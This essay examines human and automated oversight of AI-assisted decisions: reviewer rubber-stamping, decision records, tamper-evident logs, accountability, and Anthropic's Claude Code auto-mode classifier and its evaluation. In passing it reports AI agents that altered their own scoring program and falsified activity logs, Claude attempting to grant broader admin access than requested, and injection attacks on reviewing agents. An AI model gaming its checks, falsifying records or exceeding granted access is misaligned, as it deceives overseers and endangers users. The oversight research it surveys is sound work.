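Holmström's informativeness principle identifies exactly when an imperfect signal of effort improves on a contract based on results alone. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* states it as the rule that every signal that is informative about effort should enter the contract. For the insurer, such a signal is anything that happens more often when handlers think than when they don't.

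Suppose, with invented figures, that handlers review half of 1,000 claims carefully. They open the plumber's report in 95% of the careful reviews, since it isn't always relevant, and in 20% of the careless ones. They leave it unopened in 425 claims, 400 of which had a careless review, so an unopened report is a strong sign of carelessness. Now suppose the software blocks approval until the handler opens the report, and handlers comply but review no more carefully than before. They now open it in all 1,000 claims, so whether they opened it no longer distinguishes careful reviews from careless ones.

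A designer may therefore have to choose between enforcing a step and using it to learn which handlers are careful. Enforcing it can still be worthwhile if some handlers notice "overnight" once the page is in front of them. But if the designer makes every sign of care compulsory, careful and careless handlers will have the same perfect records.

The economic model fits reviewers only partly, because it assumes that employees choose how hard to work, and a handler whose mind has wandered did not choose that. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes how his work moved away from models centred on pay for performance, towards employees with several tasks and firms that rely heavily on incentives other than money. Handlers also have several tasks, so an insurer that rewards long written reasons should expect them to put more effort into writing, possibly at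 the expense of reading.

### A bolt and a reviewer

An engineer might reply that nobody ever gets this kind of guarantee, even for a particular bolt in a bridge. The manufacturer tests a sample, estimates how often such bolts fail and adds a margin of safety, and people rightly trust the bridge. Similarly, if an insurer could show that its handlers stop at least 99% of wrong proposals, it would be odd to dismiss this because one of them might not be paying attention.

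That is right, so the argument rules out only certainty in every case. The insurer can still bound its error rate, but it has to establish the bound by counting the errors that its handlers catch and miss. Proof that every handler completed every step is not enough, because they could have done so without thinking.

Reviewers learn what the test accepts, so a question that makes them think in the first week may get a stock answer by the tenth. A catch rate from a short trial may therefore be out of date a year later, even if the software hasn't changed.

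The insurer also cannot answer an underpaid householder by citing its 99% figure. It needs evidence about the review of that householder's claim, which the positive proposal is meant to supply.

### Signs that somebody else can see

The first part of the proposal is to let people other than the reviewer see signs of carelessness. The insurer's software may already show that the handler decided in twenty seconds, never opened the documents and hasn't rejected a proposal for months. These signs give a supervisor a reason to check the handler's work, but they don't prove carelessness, since an experienced handler may need only twenty seconds for a simple claim. Experiments are needed to find out how well such signs identify careless reviewers.

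*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations audit a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. Agreements need this attention more than rejections, because a needless rejection holds up a payment and somebody usually notices. But a small sample will contain few errors. Reviewer B from the earlier example catches 42 of the 100 wrong claims among 10,000 and approves the other 58. About one in 170 of B's approvals is wrong, so auditors who rework 200 of them can expect to find one mistake, and will learn more from how B handled the claims than from the results.

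The conditions of review should be visible too. According to *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), a reviewer can remain formally in the loop while lacking the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives to do the job. The paper calls this "fictional human oversight" and recommends that organisations test the reviewer's actual power. One simple test is to count how many of a handler's rejections the supervisors reverse.

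### A decision that somebody can reconstruct

A decision is traceable if a later reader can establish who made it, what evidence that person saw and what reasons they gave. This requires the organisation to store the evidence as it stood at the time. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which deals with AI agents that manage computer networks, describes a bundle that the reviewer sees and the organisation can archive and replay. It contains the proposed change, its preconditions, the required checks, a plan for introducing the change in stages, the triggers for undoing it and pointers to the evidence. The paper adds that such a bundle doesn't automatically ensure good approval decisions.

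Small omissions in a system's records can limit what an auditor learns. *DealsFlow* (Tang, Carson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that a British investment fund uses to screen start-ups. For each company, the system stores the scores, the model's identifier and the titles and web addresses of the sources, but at the first stage it does not keep the full text of the web pages. An auditor can therefore check which sources the model had, but not which passages. If a company later rewrites its website, nobody can recover what the model read from this record.

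Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that organisations should keep records of the whole automated decision process. Their framework, reviewability, borrows from English administrative law, under which courts examine how a public body reached its decision. Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, and ask which records each stage needs. They warn that people who build and run systems often don't think to record organisational matters, and that an incomplete record can point to the wrong cause.

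If the insurer keeps a record of only the handler's twenty-second approval, an investigator will probably blame the handler. With records from the earlier stages, the investigator might learn that nobody tested the agent on the words "corroded joint", and that a manager set the target of 400 claims a day after a warning that nobody could read the documents that fast. The handler still clicked "approve", but retraining the handler would not solve the problem.

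Recording everything doesn't solve the problem either. Cobbe and colleagues point out that too much information can hide what matters, whether an organisation overwhelms investigators with records on purpose or hasn't considered what they need. Indiscriminate recording also raises privacy and surveillance concerns. They recommend choosing records for the people who will use them, such as courts, regulators or the organisation's own auditors.

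### The Auditable Reasoning Trace

Most logs cover what the machine did. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *From Consumption to Reflection*, propose a record that also covers how the person responded. Their software would sit between a user and a language model and watch for warning signs, such as a fluent answer with little evidence or a quick conclusion with no alternatives. It would then prompt the user to reflect. In medicine, law, finance and similar fields, the user would go through five prompts:

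- Are you under stress or time pressure?
- What evidence would prove this interpretation wrong?
- Does your judgement change if you wait fifteen minutes, or until tomorrow?
- Would the reasoning stand up to review by a colleague?
- What outcome do you expect, and how does it compare with what has happened thirty days later?

The software would save the result as an Auditable Reasoning Trace, a timestamped record that links the user's framing of the question, the model's output, the reflection steps and the final judgement. An auditor could see whether the handler considered a sudden leak before accepting the agent's account of a slow one. The last prompt could also help handlers learn, since people who approve proposals often don't hear how the case turned out.

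Rosenbacke and colleagues say that these traces can reveal shallow reasoning and click-through, and that they prevent users from gaming the system for speed. Detection is plausible in blatant cases, such as five answers in four seconds, but the claim about prevention is too strong. A user can write "the joint might have failed suddenly" without checking whether it did, and a language model can write a convincing set of reflections in moments. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that some users may bypass the reflective steps and that the framework still needs large-scale testing.

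They also describe the trace as documentation rather than surveillance, but it is both when a manager uses it to identify handlers who click too quickly. That use may be justified, but handlers who know about it have a reason to write with the manager in mind, which makes the trace a less reliable guide to what they thought.

### Consequences, and the person who faces them

A detailed record can still have no effect. The political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which might be a court, a regulator or an employer's review board. The actor has to explain and justify what they did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An actor who has to explain their actions but cannot face consequences is answerable but not accountable.

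In *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish accountability from transparency and liability. They describe transparency without accountability as "publication without consequence", which would fit an insurer that publishes its approval times but never acts on them. They call liability without accountability "punishment without proof", which would fit an insurer that fines handlers for every wrong payment without asking what they could have known.

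The consequences in this proposal can be remedies rather than punishments. The insurer can pay the householder the missing £2,850, train handlers on gradual and sudden leaks, or move the plumber's second page to the main screen. Sanctions make more sense for a handler who repeatedly approves claims without reading them despite having time to do so. Whether the prospect of these consequences makes people more careful needs to be tested, and Chaturvedi and colleagues found that researchers had argued for most accountability mechanisms without measuring their effects.

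A later paper, Rosenbacke and colleagues' *Who Can Say No?* (2026), proposes three measures for the companies that build the most advanced AI systems: an independent supervisor who can halt certain actions, published figures for how long each system took to build and to check, and a named person responsible for every consequential decision. It proposes the last measure for banks, hospitals and insurers that use the systems too. Before anyone acts on a decision, the organisation would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. It would later add what happened.

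Rosenbacke and colleagues write that this record alone provides only answerability: "If the record can change nothing, the name is decoration." A serious bad outcome, or credible signs that the process failed, should therefore trigger a review of the decision. Reviewers would judge what the person knew and did at the time, so the person could use the record to defend a reasonable decision that had a bad outcome. If organisations punished bad outcomes alone, people would avoid difficult cases, like a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients.

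It is less obvious whose name the insurer should record. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the named person to be senior enough for the name to matter, and they want records of the earlier decisions that made a later one inevitable. On that reasoning, the target of 400 claims a day needs its own record and a named owner. If the insurer takes the easy option and names only the handlers who clicked, it may have no record of the decision that most affected how carefully they reviewed claims.

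### The record of a refused loan

In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) examines what a record of a single decision should contain. A reader with only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, see how far it reaches, work through it again and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these four uses, and includes each question because leaving it unanswered would make at least one of the uses impossible.

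The record below follows those questions and adds entries for what the reviewer opened and when the software created the record. In this invented case, a man applies to a bank for £12,000 to buy a van, and the bank's system proposes refusing him.

| Field | Entry | What an auditor cannot tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Refuse £12,000 over four years; model version 5.3; 10:41:07 | Whether the model suits this kind of applicant |
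| Why a person had to decide | Score close to the approval line | Whether the officer treated it as a close case |
| Evidence available | Summary, six months of bank statements, employer's letter; copies kept | Whether other relevant evidence existed |
| Evidence opened | Statements, 48 seconds; letter not opened | Whether the officer read the statements, or knew of the letter from elsewhere |
| Decided by | R. Malik, credit officer, may lend up to £25,000 | Whether somebody else used Malik's login |
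| Rule | Regular income in each of the last six months; confirmed parental leave counts | Whether Malik remembered the exception |
| Decision | Refused, for this application only; 10:42:31 | What Malik would have decided on other evidence |
| Reason | "No salary in March, April or May" | Whether this is why Malik refused |
| What the refusal does not establish | That the applicant lied, or could not afford a smaller loan | Whether other lenders will read more into it |
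| What it depends on | Complete statements; this version of the policy | Whether the statements were complete |
| Can someone repeat it? | The score, yes; the officer's judgement, no | What a second officer would have decided |
| Route of challenge | A second officer, within 30 days, with any evidence of income | Whether the second officer would look more closely |
| Record created | 10:42:31, before the refusal letter went out | Whether the clock was right |

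An auditor can learn from this that Malik had the authority to decide, took 84 seconds and did not open the employer's letter in the bank's system. The auditor then opens the stored copy and finds that the applicant was on parental leave from March to May and is back on full pay. Those months count as regular income under the policy, so the ground for refusal was wrong. The auditor can show why without having been there, and the applicant has somewhere to appeal.

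The auditor still can't tell what Malik noticed or thought. Malik may not have noticed the letter, may have assumed it was routine, or may have read a paper copy and forgotten the exception for leave. The applicant may not care which happened, but the bank should, because each possibility needs a different remedy.

Suppose the letter had confirmed that the applicant lost his job in March. The refusal would have been correct, and the record of Malik's conduct could have been the same. The unopened letter would still be a warning sign, but only an auditor who examined decisions that turned out well could notice it. Or suppose Malik had opened the letter and looked out of the window for twenty seconds instead of reading it. The record would look better, although the review would have been no more careful.

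### Complete records, false records

Brandes distinguishes four properties of a record that people easily confuse. Conformance means that the record passes mechanical checks, such as whether the required fields are present and the dates make sense. Adequacy means that the answers are specific enough to use, and fidelity means that they are true. The merits concern whether the decision was right. Malik's record is valuable because it can be adequate and truthful even though the decision was wrong, so the auditor can find the mistake.

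Mechanical checks can do only a little to expose careless review. Brandes emptied a record as far as its basic format allowed, leaving all 19 answer fields blank, and it still passed validation. Stricter checks rejected it, but a version that falsely changed a dissenting vote to agreement passed every check. Detecting that change would have required comparing the record with another source.

Brandes also read 25 real statements of reasons, which the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give when they restrict content. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item broke the rule. One platform had filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". The sample illustrates the third step of the observability argument, because a platform can satisfy a demand for text without giving a reason. It doesn't show that the people or programs behind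 the decisions were careless. It is also small, and a language model graded it before Brandes checked the grades.

Brandes suggests testing a record's fidelity by comparing it with one that the decision-maker does not control. This works well for events, because the bank's server logs can confirm when Malik opened the statements and which model version ran. But no second log records why Malik refused the loan, so the reason field, which an auditor would most like to verify, is the hardest to check.

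### Changed records and late reasons

Even an accurate record is of little use if the bank can quietly change it after a complaint. Tang and colleagues' system is append-only, so its users can add entries but not rewrite them. This protection depends on the application's design, and they state that the system has no cryptographic way to reveal tampering. Someone with direct control of the database might still be able to change entries.

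A common way to supply such evidence is a hash chain. For each new record, a program computes a short fingerprint h from the record and the previous fingerprint:

hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If somebody alters an old record, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. The bank could recompute the entire chain, so an outsider such as a regulator has to hold copies of some fingerprints. Later changes can then be detected, but the chain does not show whether Malik's original entry was untrue or whether the bank failed to record a case.

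It also matters who writes the entries. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that AI agents under evaluation in July 2026 altered the program that scored them and falsified their own activity logs. They conclude that the system watching an agent should write the account of what the agent did, never the agent. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues, in which some described co-workers falsifying records too. In one account, people changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. Most of the respondents who said that record-keeping had changed their organisation still thought the change was positive.

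Late reasons are a subtler problem. If the bank asks Malik for a reason only after the applicant complains, he can look through the file and choose whichever ground seems strongest. American courts guard against this by judging a public agency's action on the grounds it gave when it acted. Brandes builds a similar test into the checks, which by default flag a record created more than 24 hours after the decision, though a false timestamp would defeat the test.

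Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, propose a stricter rule for AI systems, under which software makes no lasting change until a record exists. They compare the record to an aircraft's flight recorder, which makes it possible to investigate an accident but does not fly the plane. At the bank, the rule would stop the refusal letter from going out until Malik had entered a reason. It cannot guarantee that the reason came before his decision, because he may have settled on refusal at a glance and then looked for something to type.

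The same applies to objections. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that if a colleague's warning enters the record only after the decision, the record shows that somebody heard the warning, but not that it could have changed the decision.

### The price of disagreeing

Tang and colleagues' system requires a user who overrides a recommendation to write a justification, which it stores with the user's name and the time. This is sensible if the fund worries mainly about people who ignore good advice. But a reviewer can avoid the work by agreeing with the recommendation. Sterz and colleagues noticed the same side effect in reporting rules.

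A little arithmetic shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes three minutes of writing. Managers discover one wrong approval in ten, and each discovery costs the reviewer two hours of trouble. If the reviewer thinks that a proposal has probability p of being wrong, agreeing with it has an expected cost of

p × 0.1 × 120 = 12p minutes

Disagreeing takes three minutes, so a reviewer who cared only about their own time would agree with any proposal that seemed less than 25% likely to be wrong. Real reviewers usually care about more than their time, but the incentive still pushes them towards agreeing. In signal detection terms, requiring the justification shifts the reviewer's criterion without improving d′, so a reviewer like A becomes one like B.

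*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring reviewers to document their reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing. Agreeing would then no longer take less work than disagreeing, but a handler who reviews 400 claims a day and spends thirty seconds on each reason would need three hours and twenty minutes to write them, mostly for claims with nothing wrong. Under that pressure, many handlers would soon write only "agree with assessment".

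The insurer could instead have its software select one claim in twenty at random and require the handler to give a full reason before deciding. That would mean 20 reasons a day instead of 400, and handlers could not avoid giving one by agreeing. Outside the sample, a rejection would need only a click and would send the claim to a colleague.

An applicant refused by a bank also needs a reason, whether the officer followed the machine or overruled it. The fund in Tang and colleagues' paper lets its system reject low-scoring applications automatically, but only a person can approve an investment. That protects the fund's money more than it protects the companies that apply. A bank that wanted to protect applicants would require a written reason for every refusal, including those the machine proposed.

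Putting names on records further discourages dissent, because an officer who overrules the machine leaves a signed explanation that stands out among hundreds of approvals. Rosenbacke and colleagues would keep challengers' names confidential so that junior staff can object safely, and they cite the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the line without punishment. Confidentiality works when one person objects and another decides. Malik does both jobs, so the bank cannot conceal who objected without also concealing who decided. But it can record Malik's agreements in as much detail as the objections and have its auditors read both.

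## The view that safety should not depend on the reviewer

With a good record, the bank can still correct Malik's mistake by lending the applicant the money. But if an AI agent deletes a company's only copy of its customer database, a record of who approved the deletion won't bring the data back. Some people therefore want to stop relying on the reviewer for safety. They propose having software check each action, making it impossible for the agent to take dangerous actions, or requiring an organisation to show that a system is fit for its job before anyone uses it.

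Proponents of this view argue that having a person approve every step is safer than leaving approval to a machine only if the person stops more of the bad steps.

### One dangerous command

The AI company Anthropic makes Claude Code, an agent that runs commands on a programmer's computer. By default, it used to ask permission before doing anything risky. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated check would replace most of these requests for many of its subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence behind the decision.

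For the main experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm. The automated check judged the same commands.

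| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the check caught 89%. Testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed flat. Turan's simulated reviewer caught everything when fresh and never fell below 20%, which now looks too optimistic.

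The table also shows that these testers would have added little as a second safeguard. They caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed, so together they and the check would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone. Those six are about 5% of the 116, a lower catch rate than the testers had on the rest, which suggests that people and the check tend to miss the same commands.

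Anthropic gives no false rejection rate for this experiment, but *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees. The check is therefore unlikely to catch so much simply by blocking actions indiscriminately.

### What users do with permission requests

Outside the experiment, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That figure doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which is more revealing. A plan describes a whole piece of work before it begins, and a programmer is likely to have a view on it. A request to run one command in the middle of a job gives them much less to think about. Still, plans may be wrong more often, and some users probably reject a plan to ask for changes, so the gap between 3%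 and 39% doesn't measure attention directly.

Many users have also stopped answering some or all permission requests. By June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. For these users, the realistic alternative to an automated check is no check, which may be a better argument for automated checks than the experiment is.

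### How the check decides

The check begins with fixed rules. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do edits inside the project folder, because programmers can review and undo them with version-control tools. The remaining actions go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow or block them. It first gives a quick yes or no, with a bias towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reasons through the same information before making a final decision. In tests on employees' ordinary actions, the quick pass alone blocked 8.5%, and the slower pass reduced this to 0.4%.

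The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. The agent therefore can't argue for a bad action, and hidden instructions in a web page don't reach the classifier directly. Hossain and colleagues' human reviewers did better with more context, but Anthropic found that its classifier did worse on one important test when it also received the agent's messages and the results of its actions. However, without this context, if the agent cancels job "abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a list or made it up.

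When the classifier blocks something, the agent is supposed to look for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

A hard limit works without relying on a reviewer's judgement. An agent without network access can't upload confidential files, even if everyone involved has misread the request. In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to grant a role with full administrative control. The classifier caught the mismatch. If Claude's own account had been unable to grant that role, the attempt would have failed even if no person or classifier had noticed it. But hard limits also block legitimate work. Anthropic describes its sandbox, an isolated space for running the agent, as safe but laborious, because users must configure each new capability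 and any task that needs network access breaks the isolation.

The insurer could also set a hard limit by letting the claims agent pay claims in full up to £5,000 but giving it no way to apply an exclusion. This would have prevented the agent from paying the householder only £1,150 for a £4,000 flood. But the insurer would either overpay people whose leaks really were slow or need someone to decide those claims, and that person would still have to read the plumber's report.

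### How far the evidence goes

Anthropic was testing its own product and has a commercial interest in agents that work for longer without interruption. The testers' own files were not at risk, so they may have checked less carefully than they would at work, although knowing they were being evaluated should have made them more careful. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", and real mistakes are often harder to recognise.

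The earlier version of the check did worse on real mistakes. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, it might treat an instruction to "clean up" a proposed change as permission to overwrite the history of shared code. A user who actually reads the approval request has an advantage over the classifier here because they know what they meant.

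Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This supports the experiment's result only weakly, because users had mostly chosen their own mode, perhaps keeping manual approval for riskier jobs, and a language model graded the harm.

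Outside testers provided some evidence. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the check in response, and the share of such attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried to hijack the agent with hidden instructions. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the check on, but only 0.09% succeeded with it off, so that result is due almost entirely to the models themselves.

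Anthropic writes in its engineering article that switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The study is strong evidence against routine approval as people ordinarily practise it, but it doesn't show how the check would compare with a rested expert who has a few important decisions to make and time to read.

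### More work than anyone can read

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that software companies will not have enough such experts. Code review, in which a colleague reads a proposed change before it joins the shared program, already takes 10 to 15% of developers' working hours at large organisations. When agents write more of the code, there are more changes to review but no more people who can review them, so reviewers start to approve whatever looks plausible and passes the tests.

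Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, puts the problem of growing queues into mathematical form. His main concern is with patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anybody can submit material and AI makes it cheaper to write. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in November. The work facing reviewers is the number of submissions multiplied by the time that each one needs. If this workload grows at a yearly rate g and reviewing capacity stays the same, the workload exceeds capacity after

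t = ln(s) / ln(1 + g) years

where s is today's capacity divided by today's workload. An office with twice the capacity it needs, and a workload that grows by 30% a year, has 2.6 years. Doubling its staff buys only another 2.6 years, whereas cutting the growth rate to 15% extends the original period to about five. Hiring can keep pace only if capacity also grows by a similar percentage every year. Naito calls the model an uncalibrated hypothesis, and no workload grows at a steady rate for ever, but the arithmetic explains why extra reviewers give only temporary relief.

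Naito and Monperrus draw opposite conclusions. Naito wants to limit how much material enters review, using a price based on what an office can count, such as pages and patent claims. Monperrus wants independent agents to review routine changes. People would step in when an agent is uncertain, and would still review high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable.

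Monperrus makes a good case that human review is less effective than its reputation suggests. He cites research at Microsoft in which reviewers mostly commented on style and small improvements and seldom found deep errors. His case for using agents as reviewers is weaker. He presents no new data and relies partly on SWE-bench, a collection of real reported software problems. The share that the best agents could solve rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years, but fixing a fault already described is a different task from noticing one nobody has reported. He also accepts that an attacker could hide instructions in a code change telling the reviewing agent to approve it, and that no complete defence exists.

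### When checking means doing the work again

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) discusses police officers reviewing an AI system's summary or analysis, which doesn't come with tests as code does. Older police systems produced more limited outputs, such as a risk score with a known error rate. An officer could add facts that the system lacked and decide whether the score made sense in context, without checking how the system had calculated it.

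A general-purpose language model, by contrast, can write the whole analysis. Relins and Birks argue that to find an error in it, a reviewer must already know the correct analysis or work it out independently. A reviewer who already knows it has little need for the model's version, and any other reviewer must repeat the work that the model was supposed to save. A police force therefore cannot review the analysis properly and still get the full time saving.

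This view is too strong as a general rule, because checking an answer often takes much less work than finding it. If the claims agent writes that the joint failed overnight and links to the sentence in the plumber's report, the handler can confirm it in seconds. The argument is much stronger for omissions. Suppose an AI system summarises forty witness statements and leaves out the one that contradicts the others. Every sentence of the summary may be true, and only somebody who has read all forty statements can tell that something is missing. The insurance claim went wrong in the same way, because the agent ignored the word "overnight".

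An organisation can partly address the dilemma by sampling. If officers read all the original statements for one summary in twenty, they will learn roughly how often the system leaves out something important, with a twentieth of the work of full review. However, they would not catch omissions in the other nineteen summaries, so sampling would not help the suspects in those cases.

The dilemma also applies to automated checks. People can usually agree that a command to delete a database is dangerous, so they can test whether a classifier recognises it. But Relins and Birks point out that most open-ended analysis has no settled standard of correctness, and that a second language model doesn't supply one. They therefore don't propose replacing the officer with another machine. They want police forces to prefer narrow tools where these will do, and to pause operational use of general-purpose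 AI until researchers have studied how it behaves in particular police tasks.

They are also sceptical of the compromise that Anthropic and Monperrus both favour, in which people review only the high-stakes decisions. A summary of an incident may look like routine paperwork until a supervisor uses it to decide whether a child needs protection. The system could not have predicted this when it wrote the summary, and by then nobody may think to check the original notes.

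### Approval before anyone uses the system

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that a requirement for human review can do harm even when reviewers try their best. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and found three approaches. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, a restriction an agency can avoid by adding somebody to click "approve". Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. Seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it precisely.

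Green argues that none of the three reliably protects people. Officials often follow wrong advice, and when they overrule an algorithm, they typically make the decision worse. For instance, judges in several parts of the United States have often overruled recommendations to release defendants before trial, and so detained more people.

He also argues that the requirement benefits the agency, which can reassure critics of an unreliable algorithm that a human makes the final decision. If the human can't correct the algorithm's errors, this reassurance makes the algorithm acceptable without making it safer. The agency can also blame the human when the algorithm makes a mistake. Detroit police arrested a man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect, and the police chief later blamed careless investigators. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the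 time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

Green finds the same evasion in *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer's estimate of a defendant's risk, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so courts have no reason to use one that must not change any.

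He concludes that governments should move the main safeguard earlier. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the task. If it planned to rely on human reviewers, it would also need evidence that they improve the decisions. The public would see the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after it passed a democratic review. An algorithm that violates rights or is badly suited to the decision would fail that review, even if human reviewers could overrule it.

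To meet this requirement, the insurer would have had to run the agent on old claims and count how often it mistook a sudden leak for a slow one. It would also have had to show that handlers with a target of 400 claims a day could catch such mistakes. It probably couldn't have shown that at 63 seconds per claim, and the question would have come up before the agent underpaid anyone.

Approval in advance is still human review, and a committee can rubber-stamp a report as easily as a handler can a claim. But the committee works under much better conditions, because it considers one system over several weeks, with published evidence and critics who have reason to look for faults. A bigger weakness is that systems change. If a developer replaces the model, or claimants begin to describe leaks differently, evidence from the original tests would no longer apply. An agency would have to repeat the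 process after important changes, and would be tempted to avoid this by classifying every change as minor.

Green rejects leaving decisions to the algorithm alone, and he accepts that better design, including forcing steps, may improve human review to some extent. But he criticizes governments for treating this improvement as a fact before anyone has demonstrated it.

### What automated reviewers miss

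The most direct evidence against replacing people with automated reviewers comes from the files of written instructions that many software projects now include for AI agents. These cover matters such as which commands to run and which folders to leave alone. A careless line can change what an agent does throughout the project, and no standard test can show whether a rule is true, necessary or out of date.

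Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied 2,870 proposed changes that affected such files. They collected concerns that reviewers had raised and checked that these were sound. They then gave three widely used agents the same changes and the complete project, and two people judged whether each agent's review raised the same concerns. The best agent found 3.9% of the 1,912 concerns, the worst found 1.3%, and all three together found 6.9%.

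The agents did slightly better where they could check a statement against the project or known facts, but they found almost nothing when the concern was whether a rule was worth having. One agent praised an instruction file for its correct folder structure, although a reviewer had objected that the file mentioned a folder that did not exist. The agents may also have been at a special disadvantage because they can load the file under review as instructions to themselves. In several cases they obeyed the rules they were supposed to assess.

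These figures don't mean that people notice 25 times as much as machines, because the test counted only concerns that the original reviewers had raised, and a second human reviewer would surely have missed many of them too. One of the three agents often wrote only a sentence or so, which suggests a lack of effort as well as a lack of ability. Yang and colleagues report much better results for ordinary code, where individual tools found 20 to 32% of the problems in one evaluation and the strongest tool found 73 to 77% in another. But the missed concerns were not trivial, because where the outcome was known, the people who wrote the changes had acted on 71% of the concerns that all three agents missed.

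People were not reliably doing this work either. In nearly 72% of the changes, nobody substantively reviewed the instruction file. A project that replaced its human reviewers with agents would lose judgements that the agents can't yet make, but in most of these cases no human had made one. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported an incident in which a human maintainer stopped the most serious action.

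The comparison with Anthropic's experiment suggests dividing the work between software and people. Software was far better than people at recognising dangerous commands, a task where people broadly agree on the answer and the difficulty is staying alert. People were better at deciding whether a rule should exist, which depends on the project's purpose. The insurer could have software compare every page of the plumber's report with the stated reason for a reduction, and leave handlers to decide what is fair when the policy is unclear.

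### Who judges the check

Naito objects that an AI system that checks another AI system also makes mistakes, so somebody has to check it too. A person who signs off work because an untested program approved it is certifying something that nobody has reviewed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), makes this problem a research priority. The leading AI companies increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and the report warns that their staff may struggle to understand and verify the resulting system.

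The objection isn't fatal, because people can judge an automated check without repeating every decision it makes. They can also test it far more thoroughly than they can test one another. The insurer could plant 300 errors in old claims, run the whole set through the check overnight, and repeat the test whenever the software changed. A similar test of handlers would take weeks, and the handlers might get bored or behave differently once they suspected it.

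They still have to decide what to put in the test. A check may catch all 300 planted errors but miss a kind nobody thought of, and an attacker will look for that kind. If the agent and the check use similar models, they may also miss the same errors. Monperrus suggests using several different models and requiring them to agree. Yang and colleagues' agents did miss largely different concerns, but most concerns were missed by all three, so variety alone is not enough.

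People also have to decide which mistakes are worse. Anthropic's slower second pass spared users many needless blocks but let more dangerous actions through. Testing can't determine how many interruptions are worth accepting to prevent one deleted database. A named person at the insurer should make the equivalent choice for claims, since handlers who no longer approve each payment can't reasonably be held responsible for the ones the check gets wrong.

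### From approving to interrupting

Bengio and colleagues say that as agents carry out longer and more complex tasks, people can no longer approve each action. They recommend requiring human decisions only at certain points, chosen by how risky and reversible the action is, and relaxing the requirements for agents that have proved reliable. Between those points, people would monitor the agent or review its work in batches. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, similarly divide oversight into auditing the work afterwards, monitoring it as it happens, and steering the agent.

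Some users have already moved in this direction on their own. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, Anthropic's study of millions of interactions with its agents, reports that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They appear to let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong.

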